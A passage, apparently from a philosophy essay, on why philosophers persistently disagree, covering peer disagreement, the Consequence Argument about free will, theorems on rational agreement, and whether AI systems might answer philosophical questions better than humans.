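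According to the same reply, philosophy as a whole may be the wrong group to look at when judging reliability. A newcomer might do better to consider only philosophers who start from sound assumptions, just as someone who wants a weather forecast wouldn't average meteorologists with astrologers. But we can tell that meteorologists are reliable from their record of successful forecasts, whereas the newcomer would have to settle some of the questions that divide philosophers before picking out those with sound assumptions.

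Brennan separates skepticism for outsiders, who don't yet have philosophical views, from skepticism for insiders, who do. He argues that even if a philosopher may reasonably keep her view when equally able people reject it, this gives an outsider no reason to adopt one. His argument is therefore stronger as advice to outsiders than as a criticism of particular arguments. For example, most books on a subject could be wrong while one was right and well argued, but a reader who had to choose one without reading them would probably choose a bad one.

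### Disagreement between peers

Whether insiders should keep their views is the subject of a large literature on disagreement between epistemic peers. Coliva and Doulas, in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If you have good reason to think that someone who disagrees with you is your epistemic peer, you should suspend judgment.
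2. Philosophers have good reason to think this about many of the people who disagree with them.
3. So philosophers should suspend judgment on many of the views they defend.

The standard example for premise 1 is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out what everyone owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. It would be unreasonable for either of them to insist on her own figure without checking, since each knows the other is just as likely to be right. People who think we should usually respond to disagreement this way hold what philosophers call a conciliatory view.

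Premise 2 is hard to deny. The epistemologist Hilary Kornblith concludes that he doesn't have better evidence than those who disagree with him, hasn't thought about the issue longer and isn't smarter, though he says it would be reassuring to think otherwise.

Others, including Thomas Kelly, reject premise 1. On their "steadfast" view, the original reasons still count. Suppose compatibilism is true and a compatibilist believes it because of a good argument, while her libertarian colleague relies on an argument with a subtle mistake. Both know that a peer disagrees, but only the compatibilist also has a good argument, so their evidence is not equally balanced. It would be strange if discovering the disagreement made her argument worthless.

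But the compatibilist's colleague could say exactly the same about himself. Coliva and Doulas ask what she could point to, apart from premises that strike her as more plausible. The friends in the restaurant can check the bill with a calculator, but philosophers have nothing similar. So the steadfast view may be right that she is justified in her belief, but it gives her no independent way to check that her argument is the good one.

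In some cases it does seem reasonable to stand firm. If one friend said that each person's share was more than the whole bill, the other would rightly conclude that her friend had made a mistake. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers says that no number of peers who denied the existence of consciousness would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. This is a good counterexample to the claim that disagreement always destroys knowledge. But few philosophical claims are as secure, and compatibilism and all theories of ethics are far less so.

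### Whether the argument undermines itself

Premise 1 is itself a philosophical claim, and able philosophers such as Kelly reject it. Anyone who accepts it should therefore suspend judgment about it. So it seems nobody can use the argument without breaking the rule it depends on.

A defender could exempt premise 1 from its own rule, but she would need a reason to treat it differently from other disputed claims. She might instead accept that she can't believe it and point out that it could still be true. For example, a doctor who posts online that nobody should trust online medical advice can still be right.

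The objection stops the skeptic from claiming to have proved that philosophers should suspend judgment, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to their views. Suppose a compatibilist suspends judgment about premise 1 because her colleagues disagree about it. She now has no opinion on whether she ought to give up compatibilism, which is hardly a reason to feel as confident in it as before.

It also doesn't help much against Brennan, because his newcomer doesn't have to believe any theory about disagreement. She started without philosophical opinions, and if his argument leaves her unsure whether to form any, she can continue without them.

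### Defending a view without believing it

If philosophers should not believe their views, they may seem insincere when they defend them. Coliva and Doulas describe several attempts to avoid this problem, including Sanford Goldberg's suggestion that a philosopher can *speculate* that her view is true. She then thinks it more likely than not but admits that her evidence doesn't justify belief. This is a sensible description of many compatibilists. It works less well in ethics, where a philosopher could think consequentialism the most likely of several theories and still give it only a 40% chance.

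For a philosopher to defend a view sincerely, Zach Barnett requires only that she be *inclined* toward it when she sets aside the evidence from disagreement. She could then keep defending what the arguments alone seem to her to support, even when she sees opinion moving against her. If everyone instead adjusted their views to match their colleagues', promising minority positions might disappear before anyone had worked them out. But both proposals explain how philosophers can sincerely defend views without knowing whether those views are true, so accepting either means conceding most of what the skeptic wanted.

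Coliva and Doulas try to concede less. They think inquiry always relies on assumptions they call hinges, such as that there is an external world. Nobody can justify a hinge without assuming it, so philosophers can accept hinges but not know them. People who have the same hinges can still give each other reasons, resolve their disagreements rationally and sometimes gain knowledge.

The theory gives a plausible account of arguments with a skeptic about the external world, but its application to free will is less clear. Compatibilists and libertarians both take the external world and the reliability of their senses for granted, and they still disagree. If they share hinges, their dispute is rationally resolvable according to the theory, but saying so doesn't bring it much closer to being resolved. If they have different hinges about freedom, the theory implies that neither side can know its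 starting point.

### Tőzsér on the failure of philosophy

In *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, Tőzsér (2023) argues that philosophers are not entitled to their substantive beliefs. He thinks a list of everything philosophers agree on would be "painfully modest". It would contain mostly the kinds of claims that Frances collected, along with some distinctions and the rejection of some theories. He concludes that philosophy has failed as a way of gaining knowledge, after 2,500 years of trying to establish positive truths.

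Tőzsér rests his case mainly on the record of the whole field, which he thinks poses a greater challenge than disagreement between peers. The best explanation of that record may be that philosophers' methods are unsuitable for establishing substantive truths, and a philosopher who uses the same methods as everyone else has no obvious reason to think that they worked for her.

Tőzsér considers four ways a philosopher could respond to persistent disagreement and rejects them all. She could claim to have a compelling argument, but then she would have to think herself luckier or more perceptive than her colleagues without being able to show it. She could suspend all her philosophical beliefs, but Tőzsér thinks nobody can argue for this without defeating their own argument. He also says that if he gave up his moral beliefs, he would have to toss a coin to decide what to do in difficult situations.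 She could keep the beliefs that fit her deepest convictions and survive objections, but this shows only how things seem to her. Finally, she could agree with those who think philosophical problems are meaningless, but Tőzsér finds their arguments bad and their proposed cure ineffective.

So he does not recommend suspending judgment. He believes that people are morally responsible for some of their actions and that physicalism is false, but he says he can neither keep such beliefs with a clear conscience nor give them up. He calls this position "meta-meta-skepticism" and says it ends in intellectual breakdown.

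Tőzsér reaches this impasse partly because he sets a very high standard. In the tradition he describes, philosophical knowledge requires a compelling argument, one whose premises and conclusion nobody who understands it could rationally deny. People seem to know many things without arguments like that. A historian can know who started a war from documents that another competent historian reads differently. If Hanna is right that weaker evidence can be enough for knowledge, a fifth response is to believe a philosophical claim when the evidence makes it clearly more likely than not, while admitting that one could easily be wrong. This won't help with every question, but it is less drastic than breakdown.

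### Individual and collective knowledge

Van Inwagen thinks the arguments fail but keeps his beliefs. Daly's *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement* quotes him as saying that in metaphysics "there is no information and there are no established facts to be learned". Yet Hanna points out that van Inwagen has also written that he is justified in some of his own disputed beliefs and confident that he is right. Van Inwagen suggests that some people may have an insight into an issue that they can't pass on to others. These claims are consistent because the quotation is about what the field has established, while the others are about what a single person may know.

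*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* makes the same distinction. Chalmers thinks a good argument can give an individual knowledge even when her peers reject it. But if the experts on a question seriously disagree about the answer, neither they nor the wider community *collectively* knows it. One person's knowledge becomes collective only in special cases, such as when the others defer to her, which philosophers seldom do on the big questions.

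Chalmers allows that philosophers might collectively know the answers to a few questions on which most of them agree, such as whether there is an external world, though he thinks even this is a bold claim. He finds it implausible that they collectively know whether compatibilism or physicalism is true. This seems right, because 59% agreement is too little for collective knowledge.

Disagreement therefore plausibly prevents philosophers from collectively knowing the answers to most of the big questions. It probably rules out much individual knowledge too, since many philosophers base their views on considerations that their peers know equally well and find unconvincing. But it doesn't show that no individual knows the answers. Whether someone knows depends on how good her reasons are, and the number of people who reject them is only indirect evidence of that.

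Smaller groups of philosophers may be better placed than the whole profession to answer big questions. Lewis Ross of LSE argues that philosophers rely on one another's testimony more often, and more reasonably, than skeptics suppose. He thinks a community with a shared research program can divide up the work and successfully answer such a question even while others disagree. Gaultier (2025), in *Philosophical Progress*, also considers testimony and the range of disagreement together, and asks what we should not conclude from them.

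If Ross is right, a community of compatibilists might know that free will is compatible with determinism, with each member relying on the others for part of the case. This would not help the legislator, because a community of libertarians would also have experts who divide the work among themselves, and she would have to judge the arguments herself to decide which group to trust.

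## Why philosophical arguments can be resisted

After decades of argument, compatibilists and libertarians can usually name the premise they disagree about. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers begins his explanation of philosophical disagreement with such premises. Mathematicians and natural scientists draw strong and surprising conclusions from axioms and observations that almost everyone in their field accepts. Philosophers try to do the same, but their arguments for strong conclusions nearly always contain a deniable premise, one that an informed opponent can reject without changing much else in her view.

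A consensus premise is one that the field treats as undeniable or very hard to deny. A few eccentrics may reject it, but the field can't be widely divided about it. A decisive argument uses only consensus premises and inferences that the field accepts. Both definitions depend on what the field accepts rather than what is true, so a decisive argument could have a false conclusion if the whole field shared a mistake. An argument with a deniable premise may still be sound.

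Philosophers can treat any established result in mathematics or science as a consensus premise, but such results rarely answer a big question by themselves. Suppose neuroscientists found that activity in Allison's brain fixed her decision to walk the dog a moment before she was aware of deciding. To conclude that she did not decide freely, they would also need the premise that a free decision must begin consciously. Someone who thinks she decided freely will deny this premise, and no brain scan can prove him wrong. Chalmers finds this pattern across the methods philosophers have taken up in the last century, from formal logic to experiments on people's intuitions. The premises that connect the new results to the old questions are often about as controversial as the conclusions.

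Chalmers once asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone in the field thinks establish their conclusions. Most of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. One was Harry Frankfurt's argument that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black can take control of Jones's brain, and will do so if Jones is about to choose anything other than what Black wants. Jones chooses what Black wants, for reasons of his own, so Black does nothing. Jones seems responsible for his choice, although Black would have prevented any other.

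According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, Harry Frankfurt's case of Black and Jones convinced most compatibilists but not most incompatibilists. Some critics reply that Black could have taken away Jones's ability to choose otherwise but never did, so Jones kept it. Philosophers are still arguing about the case more than fifty years later, which suggests that the argument is not decisive.

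### One person's proof, another's refutation

Someone who accepts that an argument is valid can still either accept its conclusion or give up a premise. Suppose two people agree that if *p* is true, then *q* is true. One is sure of *p* and concludes *q*, which logicians call modus ponens. The other is sure that *q* is false and concludes that *p* is false too, which is modus tollens. Philosophers therefore say that one person's modus ponens is another person's modus tollens. Both people have reasoned correctly, so checking their logic doesn't show which of them is right.

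van Inwagen, in *Thinking about Free Will*, gives an example from his own career. He had argued that anyone who accepts the principles behind incompatibilism should also accept that free actions are rare. On his view, someone who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason to do another is simply unable to do the other. A person who answers the telephone automatically, for instance, could not have let it ring. Van Inwagen accepted this conclusion. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, agreed that the argument was unanswerable and thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning a refutation that works by drawing out an absurd consequence. They agreed about what followed from incompatibilism and disagreed about whether it was absurd.

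Chalmers says philosophers often work backward from a conclusion they reject, look for the premise they have to deny, and deny it. They may learn something, because the denial can commit them to claims they would once have found surprising, but they can usually accept those claims. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, he compared the result to a map with holes in it like a Swiss cheese. Arguments rule out particular versions of physicalism or dualism, but each camp still has plenty of positions left.

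Scientists can also rescue a theory from conflicting evidence by blaming the instruments or changing a background assumption, but in practice they eventually come to regard such rescues as untenable. Chalmers considers whether philosophers have laxer standards, but thinks it more plausible that inferences good enough for science give weaker support to philosophical conclusions.

### The consequence argument

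The Consequence Argument shows how both sides can improve their positions without either giving way. Van Inwagen thought of it in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers believed free will and determinism were compatible. He later found it very hard to publish. As he remembers it, the referees thought his conclusion was known to be false, so they assumed the argument had to contain a mistake.

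The formal version combines Beta, the transfer principle that leads from N*p* and N(if *p*, then *q*) to N*q*, with a rule called Alpha, which says that nobody has a choice about logical truths. Let H describe the state of the whole world at some time before there were people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, for example that Allison walked her dog. If determinism is true, the argument runs:

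1. Necessarily, if H and L are true, then P is true.
2. So necessarily, if H is true, then if L is true, P is true.
3. By Alpha, N(if H, then if L, then P).
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. By Beta, from 3 and 4, N(if L, then P).
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. By Beta, from 5 and 6, NP.

So nobody had a choice about whether Allison walked her dog, or about anything else.

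Some compatibilists replied at once that Beta must be invalid. They took "Allison was able to stay in" to mean roughly that she would have stayed in if she had tried. On this account, premises 4 and 6 are true, since nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed, but the conclusion is false, because Allison would have stayed in if she had tried. Incompatibilists answered that Beta was more plausible than any such account of ability, especially since compatibilists could not agree on one. In *Van Inwagen on Free Will* (1986), Fischer rejected another version of the argument because it used a premise he called "highly controversial".

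McKay and Johnson's 1996 objection was more effective because it did not depend on compatibilism. Alpha implies that nobody has a choice about the logical truth that if *p*, then if *q*, then *p* and *q*. Two uses of Beta then lead from N*p* and N*q* to N(*p* and *q*). The untossed coin in Allison's pocket seems to be a counterexample to this inference. Hardly anyone doubts Alpha, so the fault seemed to lie with Beta, and van Inwagen conceded that Beta was invalid.

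He repaired the argument by changing what N means. In the new version, a truth is "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to act in such a way that it might then have been false. The truth that the coin doesn't land heads is not untouchable, since Allison could have tossed the coin and it might then have landed heads. The case is therefore no longer a counterexample.

*How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) goes further and proves that the repaired rule is valid, using a small part of the standard logic of statements about what would have happened if things had been different. In outline, if *p* would still be true whatever anyone did, and so would "if *p*, then *q*", then *q* would also still be true whatever anyone did. Van Inwagen has been more cautious. In a passage Hausmann quotes, he gives the new rule's validity a "rather lower subjective probability" than the near certainty he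 once had about the old one.

After the repair, the dispute is about the premises. Premise 6 is now the claim that nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, a law of nature might have been false. In 1981, David Lewis had already given compatibilists a reason to deny this. Suppose determinism is true and Allison kept her hand down at a meeting. If she had raised it, either the past would have been different all the way back, or the actual laws would not have held exactly. Lewis thought the laws would have been broken slightly, shortly before she decided. But Allison would not have caused this, because it would have happened before she did anything. So he distinguished the ability to break a law, which nobody has, from the ability to do something that one would have done only if a law had been broken. He thought people in a deterministic world could have the second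 ability.

Van Inwagen objected that this still credits ordinary people with the ability to perform miracles. In *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of van Inwagen's book, Graham (2017) replies on Lewis's behalf that performing a miracle means making one happen, which Lewis never said anyone could do. Graham adds an example that doesn't involve determinism, in which Alice has a button in front of her but doesn't press it because she has no desire to. She was surely able to press it, and if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand. So the recent past would have been slightly different if she had done something she was able to do, but this doesn't mean she could change the past.

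Van Inwagen would deny that Alice was able to press the button, since he thinks people can't do what they see no reason to do, a view Dennett found absurd. Graham calls Lewis's reply "decisive", but says it only undermines the best argument for incompatibilism and does not show that compatibilism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that compatibilists need not claim any power to change the laws. But it concedes that it is hard to believe in even the weaker ability Lewis described, and that a natural way of understanding how the past and the laws limit us leads back to incompatibilism.

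Even the coin counterexample can be denied. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the original Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. On that theory, either the coin would have landed heads if Allison had tossed it, or it would not have, even if nobody could ever find out which. If it would have landed heads, she was able to do something that would have led to heads, and if not, to tails. Either way, she had more of a choice than McKay and Johnson assumed. Hausmann, however, argues in *The consequence argument ungrounded* that another of van Inwagen's repairs either has a new counterexample or leads to fatalism.

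Both sides understand their commitments better than they did in 1965. A compatibilist who follows Lewis knows she has to defend abilities that people would exercise only if a law had been broken, and needs a theory of what would have happened in such cases. An incompatibilist knows he can't simply appeal to our inability to cause changes in the past or the laws. Van Inwagen recalls that incompatibilists were scarce in the 1960s and early 1970s, and thinks his work helped make them more common. A well-informed colleague told him that most specialists on free will had become incompatibilists, while most analytic philosophers remained compatibilists. That is only one person's impression, but if it is right, the argument made incompatibilism respectable without settling whether it is true.

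### How doubts add up

Small doubts about an argument's premises can leave room for a large doubt about its conclusion. Let a person's doubt about a claim be one minus the probability she gives it, so that someone who is 90% sure has a doubt of 0.1. In a valid argument, her doubt about the conclusion should be at most the sum of her doubts about the premises. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is never greater than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false.

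Apart from determinism, the Consequence Argument depends on two rules of inference, Alpha and Beta, and two premises, one about the past and one about the laws of nature. If we treat the rules as extra premises and give all four a probability of 0.9, their probabilities of being false add up to 0.4. The argument then guarantees a probability of only 0.6 for the conclusion that determinism rules out free will. If the four are independent, this minimum rises to about 0.66. An incompatibilist may have reasons to be more confident than this, but the argument doesn't supply them.

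A compatibilist who gives the same conclusion a probability of only 0.1 must have doubts about the four premises that add up to at least 0.9. If she spreads them evenly, she doubts each premise by 0.225 and so can give each one 0.775. She can then consistently think that every premise is likely to be true and the conclusion is very likely to be false. But she has to think it 90% likely that exactly one of the four premises is false. If she thought the premises were independent of each other, she could give each no more than about 0.56.

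More arguments of the same kind need not force her to change her mind. Chalmers notes that when opponents can reject each argument for a thesis without giving up much, they can usually reject a whole collection of them without giving up much either. Suppose she faces ten arguments for the conclusion, each with four premises of its own. If the conclusion is false, every argument has a false premise, so she can be 0.9 confident that all ten do and still give each of the forty premises a probability of 0.775. This makes her consistent but not necessarily reasonable. If all forty premises had seemed nearly certain before she saw that they supported the conclusion, it would be a remarkable coincidence for ten of them to be false.

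Four premises at 0.9999 each guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 0.9996, which is closer to the situation in mathematics. Someone who still gave the conclusion 0.1 would have to lower at least one premise to 0.775 or less, and so seriously doubt an axiom or a step that anyone could check. Long proofs need even safer steps, since a thousand steps at 0.9999 would guarantee only 0.9, and this is one reason to have a computer check such proofs.

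### When ideal reasoners must agree

People can assign these probabilities without making a mistake in reasoning, so even perfect reasoners might disagree. Two theorems give conditions under which they could not disagree forever. Both describe people who start with a prior, the probability they gave a claim before seeing the evidence, and revise it by the rules of probability.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose the probabilities they now give to a claim are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Then the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence.

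Suppose two detectives, Anna and Ben, both start out thinking a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty. Anna finds evidence that is three times as likely if he is guilty, so she moves to 75%. Ben finds separate evidence that is four times as likely if he is innocent, so he moves to 20%. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. The combined evidence makes the odds of guilt three to four, so both move to about 43%.

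If Ben had started at 10%, the same combined evidence would have left him at about 8% and Anna at 43%, and further discussion would have given neither a reason to change their mind. Philosophers are more like this second pair. A libertarian and a compatibilist may know each other's arguments and opinions very well, but they did not start out equally confident that a free person must be the ultimate source of her actions. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality allows only one prior, which all ideal reasoners would share, or many.

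People with different priors can still come to agree if they keep receiving the same evidence. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this "merging of opinions". Suppose two people watch the same unending stream of observations, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Each should then be certain that their predictions of what comes next will converge.

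For example, suppose one person is 90% sure that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and another is only 10% sure. Both think that if it doesn't, it is fair. After a hundred tosses with seventy heads, both will be more than 99.7% sure that it is biased. If one of them had given the bias a probability of zero, no number of tosses would have changed that person's mind.

Few philosophers give their opponents' views a probability of zero, so most of them probably meet the condition about compatible priors. But they lack shared evidence that bears on the question. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist can expect the same results from every experiment in physics and psychology. The theorem implies that their predictions will merge, but those predictions were already the same. Someone who gave compatibilism a probability of 90% and someone who gave it 10% could both see all the evidence there will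 ever be and keep those probabilities.

Both theorems also assume that people see every logical consequence of what they believe, which philosophers don't. A philosopher might already accept claims that together refute her view of free will without having noticed. Better reasoning would remove this kind of disagreement, even without new evidence.

### Seven explanations

Chalmers thinks deniable premises only partly explain the lack of convergence, because they leave open why philosophers agree on so few premises that bear on their big questions. He considers seven deeper explanations, which differ in whether better reasoners would escape the problem each describes.

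One explanation for persistent disagreement in philosophy is that solved questions leave for new disciplines, but this doesn't explain why free will hasn't been solved. More able reasoners might invent tests or proofs that settle more of the remaining questions, but we can't tell from the history of physics and psychology whether such a test or proof exists for any particular one.

Anti-realism about an area is the view that it has no objective truths. If ethics has none, moral philosophers have no truth to converge on, and better reasoners would not find one either. Chalmers has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics and about some questions of what exists. But anti-realism about ethics does not explain why philosophers disagree about moral realism itself, or about free will and consciousness. Someone could extend anti-realism to all of philosophy, but Chalmers finds that implausible.

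Verbal disputes are much easier to escape. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) complains that philosophers no longer share one meaning of "free will". Some use it for the ability to act otherwise, some for ultimate responsibility, and some for a special kind of causation that begins in the person. He also suspects that many of the compatibilists in the 2009 survey meant only that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility. More able reasoners would presumably notice such differences quickly. But van Inwagen shows that a real question remains when the problem is restated without the word "free". If determinism is true and someone is deciding between two actions that she can't combine, could she be able to do either one?

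Another explanation is that philosophical claims are far from any data. Intelligence doesn't by itself bring data closer, though a more able researcher might think of a new experiment. Chalmers objects that claims about the very small or the distant past are also far from data, and that mathematicians reach agreement with hardly any data. He asks why, if axioms count as mathematicians' data, philosophers have nothing similar. He concludes that this explanation mostly restates the problem.

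#### Trust and the division of labor

The sociological explanations are about how philosophers work. Lewis Ross of LSE, for example, describes how philosophers have come to divide their work over the past half-century much as scientists do. They break a question like what makes actions right into smaller ones, such as which goods make a life go well and how to measure them, and then break those up again. This has produced thousands of specialized papers, far more than anyone could absorb, yet philosophers remain reluctant to build on one another's findings.

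Physicists can rely on results published by a respected particle physics laboratory, but moral philosophers don't tend to believe respectable publications in their field, and would end up with contradictory beliefs if they did. Ross worries that this makes academic philosophy somewhat absurd, because people spend years on narrow papers that few will read and fewer will believe. Groups with shared assumptions do better because their members can build on one another's results. For example, researchers who want to measure welfare for an impartial theory of ethics needn't begin each paper by asking whether lying is forbidden. But because such groups contradict one another, Ross thinks any given philosopher probably belongs to one that is mistaken.

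Philosophers' distrust of each other's views may be more a result of disagreement than its original cause. It would be arbitrary to accept one colleague's view of what makes actions right when another would give a different one. But once disagreement exists, distrust can keep it going, because nobody combines the small answers. Reasoners who could read and check every paper would escape this difficulty, but not necessarily the others. For example, Ross wonders whether academic philosophy rewards disagreement, and more able people may just be better at earning such rewards.

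Chalmers accepts that professional power and emotional attachment affect which views are popular. He points out that scientists have careers and attachments too, and doubts that these factors alone explain why geneticists completed the Human Genome Project while philosophers still argue about mind and body. They more plausibly matter in combination with philosophy's lack of data, since it is easier to hold on to a favorite theory when no experiment can count against it.

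#### Human minds

The last two explanations are about human minds. Perhaps some psychological flaw stops people from recognizing philosophical truths, or perhaps, as Colin McGinn and van Inwagen have suggested, we are not intelligent enough to find them. More able reasoners would have a better chance of overcoming these obstacles than those in the earlier explanations, but only if their abilities corrected the relevant flaw, since someone with a better memory could keep track of more arguments and still be just as biased.

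On the evolutionary explanation, we have such flaws because our ancestors gained nothing from being good at philosophy. Chalmers doubts this is enough, since our ancestors presumably gained nothing from abstract mathematics either, and some of their descendants are very good at it. If the explanation is right, reasoners with a different history might do better, but we can't infer from it what they would do differently.

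### The lock and the key

Chalmers thinks that all seven explanations may be partly correct but that they don't yet show what is special about philosophical questions. He proposes looking for a mismatch between the questions and human psychology, or perhaps between the questions and the way people organize their research. A full explanation, which he doesn't claim to have, would describe both sides and show why they don't match.

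On this account, the questions might still be answerable by other means. Chalmers also mentions the possibility that they are "objectively" hard, so that no means would answer them. He finds this less plausible, partly because it isn't clear what such hardness would be. The theorems about agreement suggest one way to define it: a question would be objectively hard if several answers remained open to perfect reasoners who had considered all the evidence and every premise that rationality required them to accept.

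Whether the big questions are like this depends partly on what Chalmers calls the scrutability thesis, the claim that all truths follow, by reasoning alone, from the fundamental empirical truths about nature. If it is correct, an ideal reasoner who knew those truths could work out whether anyone has free will. People who kept disagreeing about a question with a true answer would be ignorant of some relevant fact, reasoning badly, or using words differently. But the thesis could be false, for instance because the basic principles of ethics are further truths that the facts of nature do not settle. Ideal reasoners might then have no way to know those principles, and we should not expect them all to agree.

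## The case that strong AI arguers would do better than human philosophers

If the big questions are hard because human minds are poorly suited to them, another kind of mind might be able to answer them. McGinn and van Inwagen both think that humans are poorly equipped to answer these questions, but their explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

### Minds that fall short

In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) argues that philosophical questions baffle us because of limits built into human minds, and that the subject matter of these questions is as natural as anything else. He calls a question a problem for creatures that can in principle answer it and a mystery for those that can't, so a mystery for one species can be a problem for another.

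McGinn illustrates this with imaginary beings who cannot form the idea of empty space inside a solid object. They can split a log or squeeze a lump of rubber, but they can't understand how this is possible, because the explanation involves gaps between an object's smallest parts. Their philosophers might conclude that division is a miracle. We find the question easy, and McGinn thinks some other creature might find our mysteries, such as consciousness, just as easy.

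According to *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), a reply to McGinn, he conjectures that we get stuck because we understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which these interact, and consciousness, the self and free will resist this treatment. The reply objects that we might be able to represent a correct answer without grasping it psychologically, perhaps as physicists calculate with ten dimensions that nobody can picture. If so, an AI system might find an answer that people could write down and use, even if it never felt like an explanation to them.

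In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) supposes that IQ tests measure the abilities metaphysicians need, though he says this is unrealistic. Clearly, a species with an average IQ of 60 couldn't solve the problems of metaphysics, and one with an average of 160 would be better placed than we are. He asks why the average needed to solve these problems should be 90 or 95, just below ours, when it could as easily be 130, 170 or 250.

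In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers restates this as an argument about probability. People are probably not far above the cut-off, or they would have made more progress, and it would be a coincidence if they were only just above it. So they are probably below it. Suppose people are at 100 and the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 260. The chance that it is no higher than 100 is then 20%. If the lack of progress rules out a cut-off below 90, that chance drops to about 6%.

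Chalmers doubts that it would be much of a coincidence if humans were only just clever enough for philosophy. We seem to be only just clever enough for advanced science and mathematics too, so there may be a threshold near our level at which a huge range of questions becomes answerable, given time. If we give even odds that philosophy belongs in that range and spread the rest of the probability as before, the chance that we are clever enough is about 57%. The argument depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the cut-off, and Chalmers thinks we have no strong reason to favor either answer.

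If people can't answer the big questions, he says, they might build more intelligent artificial beings, which could build still more intelligent ones, until some could answer them. Even if people can answer these questions, AI systems might do so sooner.

Van Inwagen's explanation is more encouraging for AI arguers than McGinn's, because van Inwagen thinks we need more of an ability we already have, while McGinn thinks we may lack the right idea altogether. McGinn imagines beings who have no idea of a gap, and thinking a thousand times faster would get them no closer to it. An AI system trained on their books would probably learn to treat objects as solid all the way through. McGinn also puts ethics and politics in a separate category, as questions that people may dispute but that no scientific theory is suited to answer, so his account gives no reason to expect a cleverer creature to settle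 them.

### What would be different

Some human limits are more mundane. McGinn points out in *Cognitive Closure Generalized* that people can attend to only a few things at once, forget most of what happens to them and lose track of an argument as its premises mount up. He suspects that evolution gives animals little more than they need to survive, and "solving philosophical and scientific problems is not part of the biological agenda." AI developers can use their resources differently, and optimists think that several of the resulting differences between AI and humans would matter in philosophy.

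One advantage is speed. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (July 2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes that philosophers mostly work by reasoning alone, so AI systems that do philosophy wouldn't have to wait for experiments. Bentham's Bulldog wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organization that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. Van Inwagen thought of the Consequence Argument in 1965, but McKay and Johnson didn't publish their counterexample to one of its rules until 1996. The counterexample is a thought experiment about a coin that stays in someone's pocket, and a fast reasoner might have found it in an afternoon.

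AI systems can also read far more than a person can. For *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl used models available in 2024 to identify 6,059 positions in 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and to score how strongly each paper argued for or against the positions it discussed. Noichl doubted that such models would produce interesting philosophy, but thought they could show philosophers how thousands of separate arguments fit together. A system that had read the whole literature might detect that specialists in one area rely on a premise that specialists in another have refuted.

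Human debates also tend to stop for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as when people retire, lose interest or never see the best objection to their view. An onlooker then can't tell whether an unanswered objection has no answer or nobody bothered to give one. An AI system could reply to every objection raised, including one that troubles only a single reader, and a second system could attack each reply.

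An AI system has no career to protect either, so it can argue for compatibilism and later argue against it without embarrassment. This probably matters less than the other differences, since scientists have careers too and still reach agreement. Training may also leave a system with leanings of its own.

The most novel difference is that people could run the same inquiry many times. Nobody can repeat the history of philosophy with an incompatibilist in place of Chrysippus to see whether compatibilism would still have become the majority view. But researchers could start a hundred inquiries into free will, half with AIs inclined toward compatibilism and half with AIs inclined against it, and let each run for the equivalent of several centuries. If ninety-five ended in compatibilism, the arguments would seem to favor it whatever view one starts with. If most ended roughly where they began,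 that would suggest starting opinions decide the matter.

Either result would be better evidence about the power of argument than anything in the historical record. But a hundred runs of one model would not be independent, since they might agree because of a prejudice in the books the model was trained on. Researchers would need models with substantially different training, which is hard to arrange when developers all draw on much the same human writing.

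### Knowing what nobody can check

Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This is a personal estimate of what is possible, without a date, and it doesn't assume that the systems would debate one another. The essay also makes the weaker claim that even if AI systems don't find the right answers, they will probably come closer than people do.

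The main difficulty is that philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, so it isn't clear how AI systems would learn the answers. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people know many things they can't verify. For example, we know that stars too far away for us ever to see again still exist, that the universe did not begin five minutes ago already looking old, and that a leprechaun did not appear in the author's bedroom two minutes ago, make a cup of soup and vanish.

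The essay's more philosophical examples include our knowledge that logical positivism and average utilitarianism are false. Logical positivism held that a statement is meaningless if it is neither true by definition nor testable, and average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average welfare. Evolution made our ancestors generally intelligent because that helped them reproduce, and some philosophical knowledge came as a by-product. People who build AI systems will aim more directly at clear thinking, so Bentham's Bulldog expects the systems to do better.

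Someone might object that people have insight into morality only because moral facts are facts about us, such as what we would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this can't explain knowledge of whether God exists or what time is. And if moral facts were facts about our attitudes, they would be easier for AI systems to discover, because the systems could investigate what we would care about in various circumstances.

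Another objection is that a system that feels neither pleasure nor pain might be unable to see that pain is bad. The essay replies that AI systems trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that people could build conscious systems if consciousness turns out to be necessary.

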